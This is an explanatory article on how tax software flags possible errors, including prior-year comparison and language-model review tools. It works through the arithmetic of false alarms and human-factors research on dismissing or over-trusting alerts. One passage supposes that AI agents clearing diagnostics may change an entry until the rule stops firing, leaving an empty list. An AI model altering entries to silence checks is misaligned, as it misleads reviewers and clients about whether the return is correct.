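# Automated Error Flags in Tax Return Review and Their Effect on Professional Judgement

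## How tax software flags a return and who acts on the flags

Accountants and other paid professionals use tax preparation software to draft a client's return, calculate the tax and send the return to the tax authority. The software also flags possible errors, such as a missing form, a deduction far larger than last year's, or income that appeared on an earlier return but not on this one. A flag may apply to one item or to the whole return, and a person has to decide whether it marks a real error.

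Flags fail in two ways. A false positive is a flag on a correct item, and a miss is a real error that the software did not flag. A professional who meets many false positives may stop looking into flags, or may start changing correct entries to make the warnings go away. One who sees no flag may not check the item at all. Few researchers have directly studied whether tax professionals behave like this, so much of the evidence comes from neighbouring groups such as auditors. How the products work is easier to establish because vendors publish help pages, though these pages are not evidence of how reliably the products work.

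### From preparer to signer

The preparer drafts the return, the reviewer checks it, and the signer takes legal responsibility for it. In a small practice, one person may fill all three roles.

In a firm large enough to separate the roles, work on an ordinary American individual return, the Form 1040, starts with a quick look through the client's papers, usually by a partner, before anyone enters a figure. CPA Trendlines' *Three Types of Tax Return Reviews* (2022) lists this as the first of seven kinds of review, the last being the partner's final review before signing. After the first look, the preparer types in or imports the client's documents, and the first flags appear. In UltraTax CS, a Thomson Reuters program, a diagnostics window can stay open beside the return, and its messages update with every new entry.

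The preparer should check the return before handing it on. CPA Trendlines' *Tax Review Procedures Are Your Quality Control* (2022) gives firm owners a checklist that covers whether their preparers clear all the diagnostic questions, look over the completed return, and compare it with last year's return and any projection the firm made for that client. It also raises the possibility that a stream of error-filled returns wears reviewers down. By the time a reviewer receives the return, someone else has already dealt with some of the flags, well or badly. The reviewer may then run a comparison with the prior year that produces new ones. The signer, who handles the return last, has the least time.

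American tax regulations define the signing preparer as the individual with primary responsibility for the overall substantive accuracy of the return (Tax Notes, *Sec. 301.7701-15 Tax return preparer*). In an example in the Code of Federal Regulations (2017), a lawyer gathers the facts for an estate tax return, decides how the law applies and sends the information to a computer service, which does the sums and prints the form. The lawyer then reviews the result and is the one primarily responsible for the return, not the computer service.

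Some newer products shorten this chain. Thomson Reuters' *AI-native tax preparation* describes a product called Ready to Review, in which AI agents (programs that carry out a series of steps without a person directing each one) extract data from the client's documents, run the calculations and resolve diagnostics. Full automation covers only simple returns, which no one at the firm sees until review. Wolters Kluwer, another large supplier of tax software, has offered a similar "review-first workflow" in its TaxWise program since 5 October 2026. These workflows remove the person who used to see the flags while building the return and who knew why an entry looked odd.

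### Fixed-rule diagnostics

A diagnostic is a flag that a fixed rule produces. The software company writes a condition in advance, and the software shows a set message whenever the data already on the return meets that condition.

TaxSlayer Pro, a program for American tax preparers, sorts its diagnostics into yellow warnings and red errors. A warning flags a possible oversight or gives a reminder, and the preparer can still mark the return complete and file it electronically. An error blocks both steps until the preparer fixes the problem or switches to filing the return on paper by post.

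Yellow warnings vary widely. One appears when the taxpayer is at least 62 and the return has no statement of Social Security benefits. Many people of 62 have not yet claimed benefits, so the warning is in effect a suggestion to ask the client. Another appears when someone younger than 59½ has taken money out of a pension, because a 10 per cent penalty generally applies. A third appears when gambling losses exceed gambling winnings, because the law does not allow a deduction for the excess. A yellow warning may therefore mark something to ask about or something the law does not allow, and the return can be filed in either case.

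The colours show whether a return can be filed electronically, so a red error can appear even when the tax is correct. For example, one red error appears because the return contains Form 4136, a claim for credit on fuel taxes, which the program cannot file electronically. A reader who takes the colours as a measure of how serious a tax problem is will sometimes rank problems in the wrong order.

Other programs sort flags into more classes, but the problems that must be resolved before filing are much the same. Thomson Reuters' *Tax preparation*, the help page on diagnostics in Ready to Review, describes five classes. The preparer must resolve two of them before electronic filing: errors that would make the tax authority reject the return, and technical faults in the electronic file. Resolving "severe" diagnostics, which can include large discrepancies in a calculation, is strongly recommended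 but not required. The two lower classes are alerts, such as those for unusual deductions, and informational notes. Some of the notes are tax-saving tips for the client, which appear in the same list as possible errors and errors that would cause rejection.

Tax software may not let staff clear every diagnostic, even if their firm tells them to. In CCH Axcess Tax, most informational alerts cannot be cleared because they only convey information (Wolters Kluwer, 2023). In the same program, a reviewer can sign off any diagnostic that is not severe and approve the return without changing the underlying condition.

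### Comparison with last year and with other taxpayers

A fixed rule can check whether two figures agree, but not whether a figure is unusual. Anomaly detection flags items that differ from what is normal for that client or for similar taxpayers.

The simplest version takes two numbers, last year's amount and this year's, and computes the percentage change:

change = 100 × (this year − last year) ÷ last year

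The program flags an item when its percentage change from last year, up or down, reaches a set threshold. If the threshold is 10 per cent, bank interest that rises from £20 to £23 is flagged, because it has gone up by 15 per cent. A salary that rises from £80,000 to £87,000 is not flagged, because it has gone up by 8.75 per cent, although if the £7,000 is a typing error, the tax at stake for a client paying 40 per cent is £2,800. The percentage alone doesn't show how much money is involved. It also can't be calculated when last year's amount was zero, so programs tend to treat new items as a separate category.

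Vendors deal with the small-sums problem by letting firms adjust the rule. According to TaxCycle's *Variance Options*, users of the Canadian program can set a dollar amount or percentage below which no message appears. In SurePrep, the reviewer moves a slider to hide changes under a chosen percentage. A higher threshold gives fewer false positives but more misses. Thomson Reuters' *Two Year Comparison (TYC) checklist* describes a case where comparing years works well, in which the software has misread or lost a client's W-2 (the American wage statement) and the client's income therefore differs sharply from last year's.

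Comparing a return with those of other taxpayers requires a benchmark from outside the firm. UltraTax CS can use averages published by the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American federal tax authority. Thomson Reuters' *Comparative Analysis Options dialog (1040)* gives the example of self-employed accountants, whose average receipts are $82,160 and average spending on utilities is $2,122, or 2.58 per cent of receipts. The program reports any accountant whose utilities differ from that share by more than a percentage the firm has chosen. If the firm leaves the setting blank, the program uses the average itself as the benchmark, and nearly every figure on a return differs from the average.

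The benchmark is also old. According to the help page, the printed reports use averages from tax year 2017 and the on-screen messages use averages from 2014. Both years precede the cap on the state and local tax deduction that took effect in 2018, so a reviewer who sees the comparison is seeing the client's deductions against those of taxpayers who filed under different rules.

A percentage distance from an average has a further weakness, which a standard score repairs. The standard score measures the distance in units of the group's normal spread:

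standard score = (client's figure − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely the members of a group differ from one another, and a common convention is to flag any value more than two standard deviations from the average. An accountant with $100,000 of receipts who spends $5,000 on utilities spends 5 per cent, which is 94 per cent above the average share of 2.58 per cent, so a rule set at 50 per cent flags it. If, for illustration, the standard deviation across accountants were 1.5 percentage points, the standard score would be 2.42 ÷ 1.5, or about 1.6, and the two-standard-deviation rule would not flag the bill. If accountants varied less and the standard deviation were 0.5 points, the score would be about 4.8, far above the threshold. The UltraTax CS report uses the plain percentage, so it cannot distinguish these two cases.

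Both methods measure how unusual an item is, and an unusual item may be entirely lawful.

### Language models that read the whole return

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text that generates text in reply to a request. It can process a whole tax return at once, along with a question in ordinary words, and nobody has to write a condition for each possible problem beforehand.

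Wolters Kluwer's *How to identify tax risks before sign-off* (2026) describes a reviewer uploading a return to CCH AnswerConnect Document Analysis and asking it to evaluate the issues that would matter to a signing partner. The tool returns a ranked list of risks with an explanation of each. It can turn these into a "must-fix before e-file" list and draft a note to the preparer, a memo for the file or a message to the client. The company gives officers' pay and interest expense as examples of categories that may need attention. The "must-fix" label resembles a red error in TaxSlayer Pro, but the reviewer still decides whether each item needs a correction.

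Every flag has a citation that links to the relevant part of the return. This helps the reviewer catch flags about figures that are not there, but it helps much less in judging whether a flagged figure is a problem. If the tool flags an officer's salary as low, the citation leads to the salary, but whether it is low depends on the officer's work, which the return does not record. With a fixed rule, the reviewer can read the condition that produced the message, whereas this tool gives a written explanation, which may be sound or merely plausible, and no threshold to look up.

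The same tool can compare the return with source documents, such as a Schedule K-1, the form that reports a partner's share of a partnership's income. Wolters Kluwer's *How to catch missing or inconsistent tax data before filing* (2026) describes the tool as listing both mismatches and items that appear consistent. Diagnostics do not normally list the consistent items. A match means only that the return agrees with the uploaded documents, so it does not show whether a K-1 is missing.

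### IRIS's anomaly detector

In late 2025, IRIS, a British software company, combined prior-year comparison with a language model. The product covers the SA100, the main self-assessment return that individuals in the United Kingdom file with the tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC). According to IRIS (2025), it uses OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

IRIS's anomaly detection tool removes personal details, compares the return with the previous year's, and flags items that are new, missing or materially changed. IRIS's published threshold for a material change is a difference of 10 per cent, and its help page mentions no minimum in pounds. IRIS's support article, *Personal/Elements Tax- AI Anomaly Detection Tax Year Comparison on reports* (2025), adds that the tool compares income and profit values and needs two consecutive years of returns, so it cannot make a comparison for a new client whose earlier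 return is not in the system. *AI and other fantastic upgrades*, Mrazikova's review of the changes made in 2025 to IRIS Elements, the online platform that includes the tool, still lists checks on every data point among the company's plans.

The program offers the comparison when the user clicks the button to file the return online, by which point the work feels finished. The user can choose yes to run it or no to carry on as before. Those who accept see one tab of recommendations and another with the two years' figures side by side. IRIS has since added a button that starts the check separately, though the support article records an error when users click it.

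*What's new in IRIS Elements* (Cooper, 2026) describes a July 2026 upgrade to the detector, which now also draws on HMRC's rules and help sheets, legislation and IRIS's knowledge bases. The detector looks for gaps that would make HMRC reject the return, such as a missing capital gains schedule, and for things HMRC might query later. It also suggests ways to save tax, such as a Gift Aid donation by a client just over the £60,000 income threshold for child benefit.

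The threshold for the basic comparison is public, but IRIS's product and help pages give no hit rate (the share of real errors that the tool flags), false alarm rate (the share of correct items that it flags) or precision (the share of flags that point to a real error). The company projects a 95 per cent reduction in errors once every phase of the platform is running, but this is a forecast, not a measurement of the current system. IRIS asks users for feedback on individual recommendations so that it can keep or remove patterns. A firm that wanted error rates today would have to measure them itself.

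### Two returns that prior-year comparison gets wrong

Suppose a client who pays tax at 40 per cent gives £12,000 of listed shares to a charity. UK law allows her to deduct the value of the gift from her income, which saves her £4,800, and she owes no capital gains tax on the transfer. Her return this year shows such a gift for the first time and no longer includes dividends from these shares, which were £600 last year.

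A comparison of the two returns flags the gift as new and the dividends as removed. The upgraded IRIS detector has a closely matching pattern, since one of Cooper's examples of a useful flag is dividends that appeared last year but not this year, with no corresponding capital gain. These flags are all reasonable, but they are false positives. The reviewer can clear them with the share transfer form and the charity's acknowledgement, neither of which is on the return.

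Now suppose a second client, also paying 40 per cent, lets out a flat with a mortgage. Some years ago a preparer entered the mortgage interest as an ordinary property expense, and the error has been repeated each year since. Individual landlords of residential property may no longer deduct that interest from rent, and get a tax reduction worth 20 per cent of it instead. The interest was £6,000 last year and is £6,100 this year. No flag appears, because the 1.7 per cent change is far below the threshold. The client underpays by £1,220 this year, having underpaid by £1,200 the year before. An error repeated every year looks normal in a comparison with the prior year. Income that the client has never declared is also missed, because it appears in neither year's return.

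The comparison can also flag the correction of an error it missed. If the client's other property expenses are £3,000 a year and a reviewer moves the interest to its proper place next year, property expenses fall from £9,100 to £3,000. The software flags this 67 per cent drop.

A tool that also checks entries against the tax rules might catch the mortgage error, provided the entry is labelled as interest. A comparison with other landlords might also catch it, if the benchmark were good enough. Nobody outside the vendors can say how often either method would work in practice.

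### Dismissal, deference and false reassurance

These two returns allow exact definitions of the three ways in which flags can distort a professional's judgement.

Dismissal means closing a flag without doing the required check. The reviewer of the charity gift sees "new item", remembers that new items are usually fine, and closes the message without asking for the transfer form. The return is correct here anyway, but if the shares had been in the client's own unlisted company, the relief would generally not have been available, and dismissing the flag would have let through a £4,800 error.

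Tax software makes it easy to dismiss flags or mark them as reviewed. Thomson Reuters' *Review diagnostic messages* explains that UltraTax CS users can right-click a message in the FYI tab, which lists points that may need no action, and acknowledge it. A firm can also turn off particular FYI messages in its office settings, and that choice carries over each year to returns not yet drafted. SurePrep's two-year comparison has a single button that marks all of its contents as reviewed, although changing the file later and refreshing it resets the checklist to unreviewed. These features save reviewers from rereading useless reminders, but the record can look the same whether or not a reviewer checked the item.

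Deference, by contrast, means changing a correct treatment because the software flagged it. The reviewer deletes the charity relief, or presses the client to drop it, and the client pays £4,800 that she did not owe. Restoring the landlord's old figure after the software has flagged the correction would also be deference. Deference is probably the hardest of the three to notice afterwards, because it leaves no open flags and the tax authority has no reason to complain about an overpayment.

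False reassurance means treating an item as correct because nothing flagged it. For example, the landlord's reviewer sees no flag on the property pages and moves on. Deference and false reassurance are both forms of over-reliance, which means letting the tool's output replace one's own check.

Vendors' sales language may encourage false reassurance. IRIS's *AI-powered tax preparation and review for accountants* promises that reviewers can focus on genuine risks "rather than checking every line". Wolters Kluwer likewise tells reviewers that they can "move past confirmed sections with confidence". This is a sensible way to save time, and reviewers have always spent more effort on some lines than on others. But a miss is an error on a line without a flag, so a reviewer who reads only the flagged lines will let every miss through, including those that a tired human might have caught by reading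 the whole return. Relying on these promises is safe only if misses are rare, and IRIS does not publish the hit rate that would show whether they are.

IRIS also assures accountants that they stay in control, since they can accept or override each suggestion. That control covers only the suggestions the tool makes, and the tool made none on the landlord's return.

A return may also show no flags for other reasons. The Tax Adviser's *A risk framework for AI use in tax administration and preparation*, by a former head of the IRS, lists among the risks for preparers an AI tool that misreads a source document and introduces an error without triggering an obvious flag. Where agents resolve diagnostics before a person reviews the return, an empty diagnostics list can mean either that no rule ever fired or that an agent changed an entry until the rule stopped firing. Ready to Review includes a view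 of how each agent reasoned through the return, and a reviewer has to open it to find out which happened.

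## What theory predicts when most flags are false

If errors are rare, most flags will be false even when the software is good at finding errors. This general prediction follows from arithmetic and doesn't require error rates from the vendors. Whether the software then improves a review depends on how people respond to it.

### Precision when errors are rare

Suppose a firm prepares 1,000 returns with 50 items on each, and 1 per cent of the 50,000 items, or 500, are wrong. The software has a hit rate of 80 per cent, so it flags 400 of the errors and misses 100. Its false alarm rate is 5 per cent, so it also flags 2,475 of the 49,500 correct items. These figures are invented, but they don't assume poor software.

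The firm's staff now face 2,875 flags, nearly three per return, and 400 of them point to a real error. Precision is 400 ÷ 2,875, or about 14 per cent, which means that roughly six flags in seven are false positives. The general formula is:

precision = (e × h) ÷ (e × h + (1 − e) × a)

Here e is the share of items that are wrong, h is the hit rate and a is the false alarm rate. Correct items outnumber errors 99 to 1, so a false alarm rate of 5 per cent produces about five false flags for every error.

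Even if the software caught all 500 errors, its precision would rise only to 17 per cent at the same false alarm rate. Precision depends far more on the share of items that are wrong than on the hit rate. If 5 per cent of items were wrong, the same software would have a precision of 46 per cent, and if 0.2 per cent were wrong, 3 per cent. A vendor therefore can't quote one precision that holds for every customer.

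Flags are also less likely to be correct for careful staff. *Why better operators receive worse warnings* shows this for people who control a system and receive warnings about it. The better they are at preventing faults, the fewer real faults remain for the warning to detect, and the lower its predictive value. In the invented firm, a preparer who makes half as many errors as her colleagues would see a precision of about 7 per cent, so she would have good reason to take less notice of the flags than they do.

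Reviewers have the same problem one step later. If the preparer corrects 300 of the 400 flagged errors and leaves the false positives open, the reviewer receives 2,575 flags, of which 100 are true. Precision at that stage is under 4 per cent, although the software has not changed.

Unflagged items, by contrast, are nearly always correct. Of the 47,125 items without a flag, 100 are wrong, or about one in 470. But a reviewer who treats all unflagged items as correct will still let through a fifth of all the errors.

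### When the software makes a review worse

Let f be the share of true flags that the reviewer follows up and corrects, and let u be the share of the software's misses that the reviewer finds alone. Then:

errors caught = 400f + 100u

Suppose the same reviewer would catch 300 of the 500 errors without the software. The software helps only if 400f + 100u is more than 300, where f is the share of the 400 flagged errors she catches and u is the share of the 100 unflagged errors she catches. If she stops reading unflagged lines, u is zero and f has to exceed 75 per cent. If she then follows up only 70 per cent of the true flags, she catches 280 errors, 20 fewer than without the software.

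Reading some unflagged lines lowers the threshold for f slightly. If the reviewer finds 30 per cent of the errors the software missed, f has to exceed 67.5 per cent. Even a diligent reviewer may find fewer of these errors than her unaided record suggests, because some errors are hard for both software and people to spot. The landlord's mortgage interest, for example, looks normal because it is wrong by nearly the same amount every year.

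A reviewer who reads the whole return before opening the flags has already caught her 300, and any true flag she follows up adds to that. The loss arises when she uses the flags instead of reading the return, which is also how they save time.

The formula does not account for deference, where a reviewer changes a correct entry because it was flagged. If she does this for 4 per cent of the false positives, she creates 99 new errors. Suppose she follows up every true flag and still finds 60 per cent of the errors the software misses. She then catches 460 errors, 160 more than she would alone, but deferring to 6.5 per cent of the false positives would cancel that gain. These figures count every error equally, and a firm that cares about money would weight each one by the tax involved.

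### Sensitivity and response threshold

Signal detection theory is a mathematical account of how a person or device tells a signal, such as an error, from noise, such as a correct item that looks odd. It separates two qualities that a count of mistakes combines.

Imagine that the software gives every item a score for how odd it looks. Correct items have low scores on average and wrong items have higher ones, but the two groups overlap, because some correct items are unusual and some errors look ordinary. The software flags every item whose score exceeds a set value, the response threshold. Sensitivity is the distance between the averages of the two groups, measured in standard deviations. If the scores in both groups follow the bell-shaped normal curve with the same spread, sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), comes from the two error rates:

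d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0 and 80 per cent becomes 0.84. For the invented software, d′ is 0.84 − (−1.64), or about 2.5. In *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, a doctoral dissertation on how people use imperfect warning systems, Schuler (2024) describes a d′ of 0 as performance at chance and a d′ of 5 as near perfect.

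Moving the threshold reduces either misses or false positives but increases the other. If the vendor lowered it until the software caught 95 per cent of errors, the false alarm rate would rise to about 20 per cent. The firm would receive about 9,700 false positives, and precision would fall below 5 per cent. The vendor has to raise the software's sensitivity, d′, to reduce both misses and false positives. With a d′ of 3.5 and the original hit rate of 80 per cent, the software would produce about 195 false positives, and two flags in three would be true.

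SurePrep's slider for hiding small changes moves the threshold. Checking the return against source documents, or replacing a plain percentage with a standard score, may raise sensitivity by helping the software distinguish errors from figures that are merely unusual. Tax figures don't follow bell curves, so the formula gives only a rough estimate of either change's effect.

### A quieter setting

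If the firm raises the threshold until the hit rate falls to 60 per cent and the false alarm rate to 1 per cent, sensitivity stays almost the same, at about 2.6. This is in effect the same software raising fewer flags.

| | Louder setting | Quieter setting |
|---|---|---|
| True flags | 400 | 300 |
| False positives | 2,475 | 495 |
| Flags per return | 2.9 | 0.8 |
| Precision | 14% | 38% |
| Misses | 100 | 200 |
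| Errors caught if the reviewer follows up every true flag and finds 30% of misses | 430 | 360 |
| Errors caught if she follows up 50% of true flags on the louder setting and 90% on the quieter one, and finds 30% of misses | 230 | 330 |

The louder setting is better for a reviewer who never tires. A reviewer who gives up on half the flags catches fewer errors with it than the 300 she catches unaided. With the quieter setting, she catches more than 300 if she follows up 90 per cent of its true flags. If she finds 30 per cent of the unflagged errors under either setting, she needs to follow up only 57 per cent of the quieter setting's true flags to catch more than she does with the louder one, where she follows up 50 per cent. To beat the unaided review with the quieter setting, she has to reach 80 per cent.

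Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, derived a similar result for weather warnings. In their model, the forecaster knows the probability of bad weather and issues a warning when that probability passes a threshold. If everyone obeyed, the best threshold would equal the cost of taking precautions divided by the loss they prevent, so a cheap precaution against a large loss would justify very frequent warnings. But the model also assumes that people obey less as the threshold falls, because lower thresholds produce more false warnings. When precautions cost 1 per cent of the loss and the public is mildly intolerant of false warnings, the best threshold rises from 1 per cent to about 30 per cent, and using the higher threshold more than halves the expected cost.

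The gain depends on the circumstances, and Roulston and Smith found savings of under 5 per cent where confident forecasts are rare and the public is very intolerant of false warnings. Prior-year comparison may well resemble that case, since a changed figure is seldom strong evidence of an error. Roulston and Smith also assumed the shape of the public's response instead of measuring it, and they say forecasters understand that response poorly.

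Another objection to the quieter setting is that it misses twice as many errors, and people may trust the absence of a flag more when a tool's flags are usually worth reading. If the reviewer in the table's last row stops looking for errors the software didn't flag, the quieter setting catches 270 errors. That is still more than 230, but fewer than with no software.

### When a flag is worth checking

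A flag is worth checking when:

probability of an error × loss averted by the check > cost of the check

Roulston and Smith illustrate the rule with Aesop's villagers. When six villagers run to the hillside, each loses an hour's work worth $10, and a wolf would kill three sheep worth $200 each. Responding costs $60 and the loss would be $600, so the villagers should respond whenever the chance of a wolf is above 10 per cent, even though up to nine cries in ten would then be false. In the story, they stop responding after two or three false cries.

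Suppose that checking an item takes ten minutes and costs £15. At the louder setting, a flagged item has a 14 per cent chance of being wrong, so the check pays if correcting an error would avert a loss of more than about £108. An unflagged item has about a 0.2 per cent chance of being wrong, so the loss would have to exceed roughly £7,070. Without the software, every item has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong and the threshold is £1,500. It is therefore rational for reviewers to read unflagged items somewhat less, but a reviewer who skips the large ones is falsely reassured.

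The rule separates sensible discounting of a poor tool from careless dismissal. A client paying tax at 40 per cent could lose at most £1.20 on the bank interest that rose from £20 to £23, so a £15 check isn't worthwhile however precise the flag is. For the charity gift of shares, £4,800 of tax relief may be wrong if the company is unlisted. Even if only one such flag in a hundred marks a real error, the expected loss is £48, more than the check costs. Closing the flag unchecked is careless even if the gift turns out to be correct, because the reviewer didn't know that when she closed it.

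Discounting flags sensibly therefore means judging each kind separately, which people may find hard. In *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (Keller and Rice, 2009), 36 participants steered a simulated drone while watching two gauges whose automated aids differed in reliability. The participants formed one overall impression of the system from their experience of both aids, instead of judging each aid separately. If reviewers do the same, a long list of trivial yellow warnings will make them trust the serious warnings beside it less.

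People also follow alarms in proportion to their accuracy, a habit psychologists call probability matching. Someone who knows that alarms are right 70 per cent of the time acts on about 70 per cent of them. Under the rule above, a reviewer should check either all or none of a group of flags with the same chance of error and the same money at stake. A reviewer who matched probabilities at the louder setting would check 14 per cent of the flags and catch 56 of the 400 flagged errors. At the quieter setting, she would catch 113 of the 300 flagged errors.

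To apply the rule, someone must also decide whose costs and losses count. The firm pays for the ten minutes, while the client pays most of the extra tax, interest or penalty. A reviewer working to a fixed fee who counts only her own costs will close flags that her client would want her to check. Roulston and Smith make a related point about forecasters, that anyone who issues a plain yes-or-no warning has assumed a ratio of cost to loss for the people who receive it. A software company that sets a single 10 per cent threshold for every client likewise assumes one ratio for all of them.

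### Acting on alarms and trusting silence

Human factors research, the study of how people work with machines, has tested responses to imperfect alarms since well before accounting firms bought anomaly detectors. Much of it builds on *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (Meyer, 2004), which distinguishes compliance, or acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, or holding back when no alarm sounds. In tax review, dismissal is too little compliance, deference is too much compliance, and false reassurance is too much reliance.

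On Meyer's analysis, a rational person would decide separately how readily to act on alarms and how far to trust silence. The first should depend only on the precision of the alarms and the second only on the share of silences that are right, so false positives should not affect trust in silence. People do not always behave this way. *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (Meyer, 2001) reports an earlier experiment in which students used a warning indicator in a simulated production task. They adjusted partly to how valid the warnings were, but kept responding to worthless ones until the end.

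Dixon and Wickens (2006) found the two responses roughly independent in a simulated drone flight, where an aid that was right about two-thirds of the time made either false alarms or misses. False alarms hurt how well pilots watched the gauges, and misses hurt their other tasks, because they had to keep looking for faults themselves. However, the aid made only five mistakes of its kind in the whole experiment, which left little data to judge from.

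Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, ran a stronger test with 32 students. Each student used a joystick to hold a drifting target in place while watching a gauge that was hard to read, and pressed a key if the gauge left its safe range. This failure occurred in 40 of 80 scored trials. One group had no help, and the other three had an automated voice alert. For one of these three groups, the alert was always right. For another, it sounded at every failure but also on 32 of the 40 trials without one, a precision of 56 per cent. For the last group, it never sounded falsely but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The experimenters told the students which way an imperfect alert would err.

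| Alert | Detection of failures (d′) | Average response time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.03 | 0.82 seconds |
| Always right | 3.20 | 0.42 seconds |
| Many false alarms, no misses | 2.04 | 1.91 seconds |
| Many misses, no false alarms | 2.61 | 0.88 seconds |

Students with the false-alarm-prone alert did worse than students with no alert, so software can make a check worse in practice as well as in arithmetic. The first group agreed with 93 per cent of the true alarms but also accepted 35 per cent of the false ones, which accounts for most of their lost accuracy. They also took about four times as long to respond to true alarms as students whose alert never erred, presumably because they checked the gauge first. For tax review, the comparison suggests that frequent false flags would lead to deference and wasted time at least as much as to dismissal.

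The students whose alert missed four failures out of five caught 95 per cent of those it missed, so u in the earlier formula was 0.95 for them. That is a high standard for any reviewer, but the students knew how often their alert missed failures, and tax reviewers do not expect their software to be that bad.

False alarms also reduced students' trust in the alert when it was silent. Students in the false-alarm group had no reason to watch the gauge during quiet periods, because their alert never missed a problem. Yet they steered worse during those periods than students with a perfect alert, which suggests they kept glancing at the gauge. Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005), in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, had seen signs of this earlier by tracking pilots' eyes. Dixon and colleagues suggested that frequent alarms disrupt the other task,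 or that people notice false alarms at once but misses late or never, so false alarms affect their view of the whole system.

Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012), in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance in an Aided Visual Scanning Task*, tested the second explanation. Sixty students looked for the digit 3 in blurred images, and a red or green cue before each image told them whether to expect it. Because green cues were as visible as red ones, and the students learned after every image whether they had been right, misses were as noticeable as false alarms. The pattern still appeared. When 75 per cent of the red cues were correct, students gave no weight to the green cues, although 90 per cent of those were correct. When 95 per cent of the red cues were correct, students did use the green ones. Changing the accuracy of the green cues had no detectable effect on how students treated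 the red ones. Wiczorek and colleagues concluded that noticeability in its simple form couldn't explain the result, and proposed that people may fear a miss more than a false alarm.

If tax reviewers behaved like these students, they would distrust a noisy tool a good deal and take little false reassurance from it. They would keep reading unflagged lines because the flags had proved unreliable. They would be more tempted to stop with a more precise tool, which is the reason to doubt the quieter setting.

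Other results conflict with the claim that false alarms do more harm than misses. Schuler describes an experiment by Wickens and Colcombe (2007) in which student pilots watched for air traffic conflicts with an aid that was right 75 per cent of the time. They did better when its false alarms outnumbered its misses by four to one than when the two were equal. In a simulated chemical plant, Gérard and Manzey (2010) found that people changed their behaviour sharply in response to small increases in misses, and less in response to false alarms. In Schuler's own experiment, 125 participants adapted their responses to alarms and to silence independently, much as Meyer's rational person would. The asymmetry that Dixon and colleagues found therefore appears in some tasks but not others, and researchers still dispute its cause.

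### What checking changes

Unlike the students looking for blurred digits, a tax reviewer can often look up the answer, because the client's papers are in the file. Being able to check strongly affects whether people ignore alarms.

Schuler summarises four experiments by Manzey and colleagues (2014), which varied the precision of alarms in the simulated chemical plant from 10 to 90 per cent. When participants could not verify alarms, many ignored those of low precision. Some ignored nearly all of them, but only where precision was 50 per cent or less, and both settings of the invented tax software fall in that range. Participants ignored far fewer alarms when they could verify them, and still ignored fewer when verifying took more effort. They went back to ignoring alarms when the other task became more demanding.

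Schuler's meta-analysis of many such experiments found a similar pattern. People more often followed alarms without checking them as precision rose, and more often checked them as it fell. Low precision therefore creates extra work but does not always lead people to dismiss alarms. Dismissal becomes more likely when they lack the time or documents to check, and time is short in the weeks before a filing deadline.

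People often make poor use of a good tool. In the blurred-digit experiment, students who had both the images and the cues scored lower than they would have by simply following the cues. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* reports a similar loss with an aid whose d′ was about 3. The combined performance of person and aid was close to that of the least efficient comparison model, and well below the efficiency of two people working together. In both tasks, the machine was better than the person. It is far less clear that tax software is better than a tax reviewer at judging an unusual item, and it isn't a mistake to make little use of a weak tool.

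### The 70 per cent threshold

Wickens and Dixon (2007) estimated how reliable an imperfect aid must be to avoid being worse than none. They defined reliability as the share of all cases, flagged and unflagged, that the aid classified correctly. Using 35 comparisons between people working with and without an aid, they put the break-even point at 70 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 63 to 77 per cent.

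Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, repeated the exercise for the US Federal Aviation Administration, with stricter rules for including studies and a finer measure of benefit. From 34 comparisons in 12 studies they estimated a break-even point of 65 per cent, but the interval ran from 39 to 72 per cent. Only two of the 12 studies found that an aid did harm, and both came from the same research group and used very similar tasks. Without those two, they could not have estimated a break-even point. They found no reliable link between an aid's precision and its benefit.

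The 70 per cent reliability threshold is nearly useless for tax software, because reliability counts every unflagged correct item as a success and most items on a tax return are correct. The invented software classifies 94.9 per cent of items correctly at its louder setting and 98.6 per cent at its quieter one, but a program that never flagged anything would score 99 per cent. Rein and colleagues had the same difficulty with a system that predicts when aircraft will pass too close to each other. It met the threshold comfortably when they counted all the pairs of aircraft it had rightly ignored, and fell below it when they counted none. A vendor's claim of "95 per cent accuracy" is therefore of little use to a buyer without a hit rate and a false alarm rate.

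### Rare errors and late feedback

Most of these experiments used students and made faults common to collect enough data. Half the trials in the gauge and blurred-digit experiments contained a fault, compared with one item in a hundred in the invented firm. At least one experiment has varied the false positive rate for auditors, whose work is closer to tax review. A firm that wanted its own values of f and u would have to measure them on its own returns.

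Feedback differs even more. In the gauge experiment, the screen flashed green or red after every trial. A tax reviewer discovers a false positive within minutes, when the client's document supports the entry, but she discovers an error the software missed only if the tax authority or a later preparer finds it, which may take years or never happen. She will therefore learn that flags are usually wrong, but almost nothing about how many errors go unflagged.

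Dismissal makes this worse, since a reviewer who closes a flag without checking it doesn't find out whether it was true. Her first impression of the software can then last a long time. At a precision of 14 per cent, if every flag is equally likely to be true, the first ten flags she checks have a 22 per cent chance of all being false. On the invented figures, she would have checked ten flags by her fourth return.

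## Experiments with auditors

An auditor checks a company's accounts for its investors and gives an opinion on whether they contain a material misstatement, an error or fraud large enough to matter to those investors. Like tax reviewers, auditors rely on documents that the client supplies, work to a time budget, and may never find out which errors they missed, and many now use software that picks out unusual figures. Researchers have tested auditors' reactions to automated warnings more directly than those of any other accounting professionals, including tax reviewers.

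Auditing standards require professional scepticism, which means questioning the evidence and following up signs of misstatement, which auditors call red flags. Software may show a red flag in a message, or may only draw a chart in which the auditor has to notice the odd figure. Mays Business School's *Spotting Problems vs. Taking Action* (2025) describes research by Emily Blum and Richard Hatfield that separates recognising a risk from taking steps to investigate it. The distinction also matters in tax review, because a reviewer who dismisses a flag has already seen the warning, so a clearer one may not change what she does.

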